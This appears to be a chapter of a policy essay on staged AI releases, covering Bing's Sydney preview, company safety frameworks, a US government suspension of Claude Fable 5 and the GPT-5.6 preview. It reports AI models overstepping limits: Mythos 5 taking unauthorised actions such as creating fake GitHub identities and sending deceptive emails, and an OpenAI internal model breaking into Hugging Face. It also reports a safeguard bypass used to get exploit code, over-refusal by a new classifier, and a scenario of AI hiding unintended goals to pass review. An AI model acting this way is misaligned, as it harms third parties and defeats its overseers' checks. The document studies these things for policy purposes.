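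Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product the user meant. After the launch, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

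The Indian trial had therefore produced a warning, as it should have, but the warning does not seem to have reached anybody who could delay the launch. This may have been simple disorganisation, though a company under less pressure would have had more time to search its own forum before releasing a chatbot to the public.

Other evidence of haste is more direct. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had advised Microsoft to move slowly (cited in The Siasat Daily, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*). At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

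A safety review cannot reliably delay a release if a company can skip it when in a hurry. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review models before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* described the board to the British government as a comprehensive process that Microsoft had set up in 2021, well before any law required one. According to a later New Yorker investigation, as relayed by Madhyamam, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in those tests, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

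The waitlist did some good by limiting the number of people who encountered Sydney. Microsoft responded within days by capping conversations at five turns, because it had found that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone about five weeks after the preview began (Fortune, 2023).

### Stages that follow price

Microsoft let people move up the Bing waitlist by making its products the defaults on their computers and installing the Bing app. This helped Microsoft compete with Google, but it gave no priority to people who might find a fault or who could cope well with one.

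Companies can also use price to decide who gets access first. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for subscribers on its more expensive plans. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through a user's connected accounts without being asked. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to people paying $20 a month. Fortune described the change as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta's Muse agent, which more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up by late October.

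A high price keeps the first group of users small, which limits damage, and OpenAI could have used those three months to find and fix faults. But people who pay more are not necessarily safer users. They may have more money in the accounts they connect and more important people in their address books. An agent's mistaken emails can also reach people who never chose a plan. OpenAI could instead have ordered the stages by risk, letting every subscriber's agent read and draft at first and make purchases later. Outsiders cannot tell from the price alone whether the company would have delayed the December step if the autumn had gone badly.

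Shortages of computing capacity can also look like caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was considering a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. It had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, because existing customers were using so much of its Astra model that it was running short of capacity. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought the halt in subscriptions was a safety measure too.

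### Users who do not want to lose a product

Once people depend on a product, they too may put pressure on the company. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older model from the menu. Users protested at once. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. About a day later, Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

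OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it lost little by bringing the model back. A company that withdraws a model because it harms people would face the same protests, but giving in would expose people to that harm again. Some of the strongest objections might come from the people being harmed, since users can become attached to a model that flatters them.

This is a small case of Collingridge's dilemma, because users come to rely on a product while the company is still learning what is wrong with it. The company can reduce the problem by telling people at the start of a stage that their access may end, and by letting them export their conversations. It should also decide how to support users who are distressed by losing access. These measures will not help much if the company discovers the harm only after hundreds of millions of people have joined.

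### What companies promise if a rival goes first

Some companies' safety rules address competition directly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among others (Fortune, 2025).

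These conditions make the clause much better than a promise to match whatever rivals do, but the company could still lower its standards a long way. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 9, 8 and 4 out of ten. The two careful companies could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the careless one. Each might also judge that it was adding little risk, because criminals could already get similar help from the careless company's model. If a fourth company then appeared with a score of 2, the two careful companies could drop to 3.

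OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

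Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026, the company's promises depend on its competitive situation. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

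Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Its two promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model that is only very good at hacking would not qualify. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it restricted Mythos Preview though neither promise required it to.

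Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but any company can make it, since every company is likely to consider itself careful. Outsiders should therefore expect a company that makes this argument to say which rival it means, what that rival has done, and how much the company would actually lose by waiting.

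Promises that depend on what others do can still be valuable. In the shopping agents example, when shipping early cost an extra £4 million, each firm was willing to wait if it trusted the other to wait. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could produce that outcome, provided the companies can see what the others are doing. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

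### When caution pays

Companies also have commercial reasons to wait. A business that wants a chatbot for its website, for example, doesn't want one that insults people. OpenAI argued in 2022 that safety and usefulness often go together, and noted that customers strongly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow instructions, to the original GPT-3.

A bad launch can also cost a company more than it would lose by waiting a week to check its advertising. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft launched one in Bing. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February 2023 the shares of Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in value.

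These incentives work best when customers notice the harm and dislike it. They are much weaker when customers like the harmful behaviour, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, or when it hurts people other than customers, as AkiraBot's spam did. They are also weak for disasters that would cause more damage than the company could pay for, because its losses are limited to what it owns.

Even so, companies gave up revenue in 2026. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview, a model many businesses would have paid for, to only about fifty organisations. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from its subscribers for 13 days. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

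OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed TechCrunch's report that the pause followed a series of safety incidents. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed the first phase of training its next frontier model by six weeks without any such incident. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said in September that focusing on safety would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

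None of these companies has shown how much money it lost, and delays in training are not the same as delays in release. But the examples show that competition does not make waiting impossible. They also fit the idea that firms would prefer to wait if others did. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's public appeals for restraint, and Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since called for shared safety standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Agreeing on these standards is harder than calling for them. The Information, in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, expected OpenAI to find it difficult to decide how to slow AI down, let alone to get every leading developer to agree.

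### Restriction as publicity

A company may also restrict a model because the restriction attracts attention. Altman accused Anthropic of this in 2026, calling its warnings about Mythos "fear-based marketing". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that says its model is too powerful for the public also advertises the model's power to businesses, and those chosen as early partners may feel privileged. People made similar complaints about GPT-2 in 2019.

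Within weeks, OpenAI restricted access to a cybersecurity model of its own. The decision weakens Altman's criticism, since OpenAI presumably had some reason to keep the model from the public. OpenAI might also have been copying a rival's successful promotion, so the restriction does not prove that the danger was real.

The outside testers' results with Mythos Preview are more helpful evidence, because the testers had nothing to sell. Anthropic itself published the count of flaws its partners found, but the count would be hard to invent because other companies have to repair the flaws. So there was a real danger to guard against, whatever else Anthropic hoped to gain.

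A company can want both safety and publicity. Outsiders can judge a restriction without knowing which motive is stronger, by looking at what the company gives up and what would end the restriction. Publicity alone would explain a dramatic announcement followed by a quick general release better than it would explain keeping a model from most paying customers for months, although even that might be worthwhile if the attention sold enough of the company's other products. Mixed motives also don't prevent a restriction from protecting people. Keeping a hacking tool from criminals helps protect a water company even if the developer also enjoys the publicity.

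### How to tell a stage from a launch schedule

A staged deployment and a gradual marketing campaign can look much the same from outside, since both begin with a few users and end with everyone. They differ in how the company makes its decisions.

| What to check | Suggests a real stage | Suggests a launch schedule |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop the release | The company published a threshold beforehand | The company promises only more testing |
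| The date | It depends on the findings | The company fixed it before testing ended |
| Early users | The company chose them for what they might reveal or the risks they pose | They paid more or did the company a favour |
| The version tested | It is the one that users will get | It is an earlier one |
| Users' reports | The company can name changes it made because of them | Nobody can say who reads them |
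| Earlier releases | Some ended in a delay or withdrawal | All of them went ahead on time |

The launch date is often the easiest sign of commercial pressure to check. Windows Central relays a report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run its tests. A source complained that the company had planned the party "before knowing if it was safe to launch". A company may need to book a venue early, but cancelling will then be embarrassing. It would do better to hold the party after the safety review has cleared the release.

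Published safety thresholds are useful only if the product could plausibly fail them. A promise to stop if a chatbot causes a thousand deaths, for example, commits the company to very little. Past delays are better evidence that a company will wait, because it loses something by delaying, though a company that has never delayed may just have made safe products. Twenty releases on schedule give an outsider more reason for suspicion than two, especially if some of those products later caused harm that the company's early users had reported.

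Written reasoning can help if the company writes and dates it before making the decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A company could write such a document for each gate and publish it when access widens. Readers could then check whether it had considered the bad reports from its preview as well as the good ones.

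Most real releases will show a mix of caution and commercial pressure. Microsoft began its Bing preview with a limited group and quickly shortened conversations when users reported trouble, so the preview was more than a marketing campaign. But Microsoft also rewarded people on the waitlist for using its other products, and its executives had missed complaints from the earlier trial in India. Five weeks after the preview began, Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone, without ever having told the public what findings would have made it wait longer.

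## Who else can control the decision to widen access

Microsoft could open Bing's chatbot to everyone without stating its conditions because no regulator had to agree. By contrast, an American drug company must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people. If the FDA is worried, it can stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold. The agency then has 30 days to explain the hold in writing, and another 30 to reply once the company has answered its concerns.

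An outside gatekeeper can wait more easily than a company can, because it loses no sales to a rival. But it usually knows the product less well, and it may be slow, since officials get more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless delay. It can also favour companies it likes. Requiring the gatekeeper to meet deadlines and give written reasons limits these problems. When the US government began to control the release of AI models in 2026, it had few such rules.

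### The executive order of 2 June

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to turn such arrangements into a system within 60 days.

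Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Because this period comes before the limited preview, the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

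An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called the reduction a minor win for the technology industry but said companies still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

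The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order creates the government test a mandatory system would need, one that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

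### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the company received a directive under a different power, export control, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from going abroad. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under American rules, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

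Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that sent Fable a message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening, just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

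Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that recalling every model with one narrow bypass would force all the leading developers to stop releasing new models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and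 based on technical facts.

Anthropic's later tests supported its claim about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though the government's own account would be better evidence.

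On 12 June, nobody could be sure what else the bypass could unlock. A method that unlocks a harmless task may also unlock a dangerous one, and attackers could have looked for dangerous uses while Anthropic investigated. A pause of a few days to check was defensible, but the government should have said in writing what it was worried about and what would end the pause. Targeting foreign nationals also fitted the problem badly, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well.

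The government let Anthropic restore some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work.

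During the 19 days that Fable was unavailable, nobody could learn anything from its use. Anthropic did find and close a gap in its safeguards, though it could probably have done that with the model running. The episode showed that a developer needs to be able to withdraw a model from some users without cutting off the rest. Anthropic might have kept Fable running for most Americans if it had been able to check users' nationality.

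Companies and governments also had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first of these. If the government adopted such a scale, it could announce in advance what score would justify withdrawing a model, though somebody other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

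### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had planned to launch it openly. In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

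A source told Axios that the government stepped in to make sure the safeguards were adequate, because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback on them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

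OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It agreed to the request because it saw this as the surest route to a broad release within weeks. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary. But it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a rival's best models offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

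OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the company's critical level for hacking. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers.

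CAISI ran more tests, and on 7 July the government cleared the model for a broad launch, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. OpenAI released it two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, but Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) does not list any, so outsiders can't tell whether the government's involvement led OpenAI to fix a dangerous fault or only to adjust a few settings.

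The preview was a reasonable way to test whether the safeguards blocked users too often, because twenty companies doing real work would soon have noticed. But like Anthropic's Glasswing partners, these companies could reveal little about misuse.

In both cases, the government said it was concerned about what users might do with the models, but the models could also do harm that no user had asked for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that, in the UK AI Security Institute's July hacking tests, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. Better classifiers for users' requests may do little to prevent such actions.

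### A framework the public cannot read

On 4 August, the White House met the leading AI companies, and they agreed to the framework that the June order had called for. The administration decided not to publish it. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) reported the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

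Nolan gathered some of the framework's contents from sources and other news reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one source said it did not clearly define either term. Companies submit a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several parts of government have up to 30 days to review it.

Models with open weights appear to be outside the framework. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. Some developers of open models are unhappy because they fear customers will prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

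The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary only in name, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. The Center does not think restricting Anthropic's models was necessarily wrong, and it wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power of this kind. Its main worry is that an administration could abuse the power, for example by secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other party's, or by approving a company in which the president's family had invested while delaying its competitor.

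Officials have a reason to keep their hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to pass published tests and criminals might learn something useful from them. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could also publish the deadline, which office decides and how to appeal without helping criminals.

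### What the law already requires

Existing laws that bear on staged deployment mostly require developers to assess and report risks. They largely leave the decision to widen access with the company.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that sets out one way for developers of such models to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply above a higher threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, and impose the most requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

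| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since August 2025, for companies that sign | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Before release | Judge whether the risks are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a report on the model and its catastrophic risks | Publish a similar report |
| Staged access | Listed as one possible safeguard | Not required | Not required |
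| After a serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |

Of the three, only the EU code mentions staged access directly. Its examples are limiting access to vetted users, widening it gradually based on monitoring, and holding back the weights at first. A company that signs the code also promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself.

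In California, a developer's duty to publish a report on a model can begin with a preview. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If twenty companies get a model for their own work, the developer should publish its report before or as they start. A developer might argue that its preview is only an evaluation, so the state would have to look at what the companies do with the model. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which the public does not normally see.

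A short deadline for reporting incidents can matter as much as a rule about release. If a model emails confidential files to strangers on the third day of a two-week preview, a regulator that hears within 72 hours can question the company before it widens access, but 15 days will usually be too late. However, both state laws define serious incidents narrowly, so a case like this might not qualify.

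### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most capable models, none of which was law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

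The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let a regulator stop a dangerous model, but it would not require companies to meet binding federal safety standards first. Trahan wants a civilian agency whose work people can see and question to oversee AI, rather than the national security agencies that now have a large role in it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a developer could not proceed just because nobody had objected. Any such law has to specify whether a limited preview counts as a release. If it does, the developer must seek approval before it has evidence from outside users, but if it doesn't, a company could admit millions of people and call it a preview. A sensible law would require only notice for small previews and approval above a fixed number of users, with a lower threshold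 for models that could help someone kill people.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable in less than six months.

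Other bills are narrower. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident.

Any power to block a release may also face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies restrictions on publishing a model or offering hosted access as prior restraints, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. American courts seldom allow prior restraints. A law with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than an unpublished framework.

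### Agreements between companies to wait

Companies could also agree among themselves to wait, since each may be willing to delay if its rivals do. In the United States, however, such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and two competitors that promise each other not to launch before October are restricting what customers can buy.

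Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that banned members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this justification because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for the sake of safety would risk having their justification rejected for the same reason.

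On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The case is difficult to make because courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and four executives can hold the same opinion without having made one. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage useful conversations, because companies that lose an antitrust case pay triple damages.

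Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for many purposes. An exemption for safety talks would also let competitors privately discuss launch dates, and customers would struggle to tell which delays were really about safety.

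Companies have more freedom to agree on how to measure a danger than on when to release a product. Anthropic and its competitors, for example, are drafting a scale for bypasses. The makers of the two shopping agents could similarly agree to run the same test for unauthorised purchases and publish the results, but decide separately when to launch. This would not guarantee that either waited, but each maker could see whether the other's agent had a serious fault, and so could customers.

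If the companies want a guarantee that everyone will wait, they need the government to require it. If a law imposed the same 30-day wait on every developer, they would not need a private agreement. Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which would also protect it from being singled out again.

### The argument against delaying public release

All these proposals assume that delaying a release makes people safer. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published in July 2026, argues that a delay may make people less safe if the developer keeps using the model internally.

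The essay is mainly about AI systems powerful enough to take over from humans, for their own ends or for a small group of people. A company will first use a predecessor of such a system internally, to do AI research and build the more powerful successor. If the predecessor has goals its developers did not intend, it can pass them on to the successor. By the time officials check the successor before its public release, they may be unable to stop it. The successor may be able to appear safe, and the company and the government may badly want to use it.

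Delay also leaves the public with older models. People outside the company know less about what AI can do, and safety researchers have weaker systems to study and use in their work. A few executives and officials have the strongest tools to themselves. The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

A little arithmetic shows why slowing both makes a difference. If a company's best model improves by g points a month and the public gets each model d months late, the public is behind by

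g × d

points. With an improvement of two points a month, a three-month delay leaves a gap of six. If the company then uses its private models to double the speed of its research, the same delay leaves a gap of 12. A rule that delays only public release increases d. A rule that also slows internal research reduces g.

In 2026 the companies chose most of this delay themselves. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview publicly in April, so outsiders knew roughly what it could do but couldn't check for themselves.

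The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, at least for the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but argues that the effect over a few years is unclear. Gradual releases help society learn about the risks and let more people work on defences, whereas a long delay followed by a sudden jump could leave everyone unprepared. The essay also concedes that public models speed up AI research at rival companies, and that this is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing them.

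The essay is least convincing about Mythos Preview, which it argues Anthropic should probably have released soon after training because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. Preventing smaller harms, such as a criminal shutting down a hospital's computers, is also worth some delay. If Mythos Preview had been public from the start, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws that Anthropic's partners found, before anyone had repaired them.

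The essay's case is much stronger against delays that continue after defenders have had their head start, or after similar models are available elsewhere. Such delays protect few people and still keep researchers away from the model. Releasing a model with its dangerous functions blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, avoids much of the conflict, because the public can study most of what the model does. This works better for biology than for hacking because, as the essay points out, developers can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much, while people who protect computers need many of the same answers as people who attack them.

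Another concern in the essay is that making developers liable for harm would delay public releases without restraining internal use, which it says causes no direct harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample to that last claim, since it came mainly from a model available only inside OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions against third parties would presumably cover such a case, giving companies a reason to be careful before release as well as after.

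Officials may already have adopted part of the essay's recommendation. Nolan cites an Axios report that companies would limit their own employees' access to a model during the 30-day government review. This would keep a company from using the model to build its next one during that month.

A complete ban on internal use would be a serious loss, because Anthropic and OpenAI both found faults through staff use that their tests had missed. In a footnote, the essay suggests a better arrangement, using a model where less is at stake before using it for AI research. During a government review, for example, fifty monitored employees could use the model for accounts and customer letters, while the company kept it out of its successor's training. To check compliance, the government would need inspectors with access to the company's logs. As long as the review is voluntary, a company that would lose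 its best research tool for a month has a strong reason not to submit the model.
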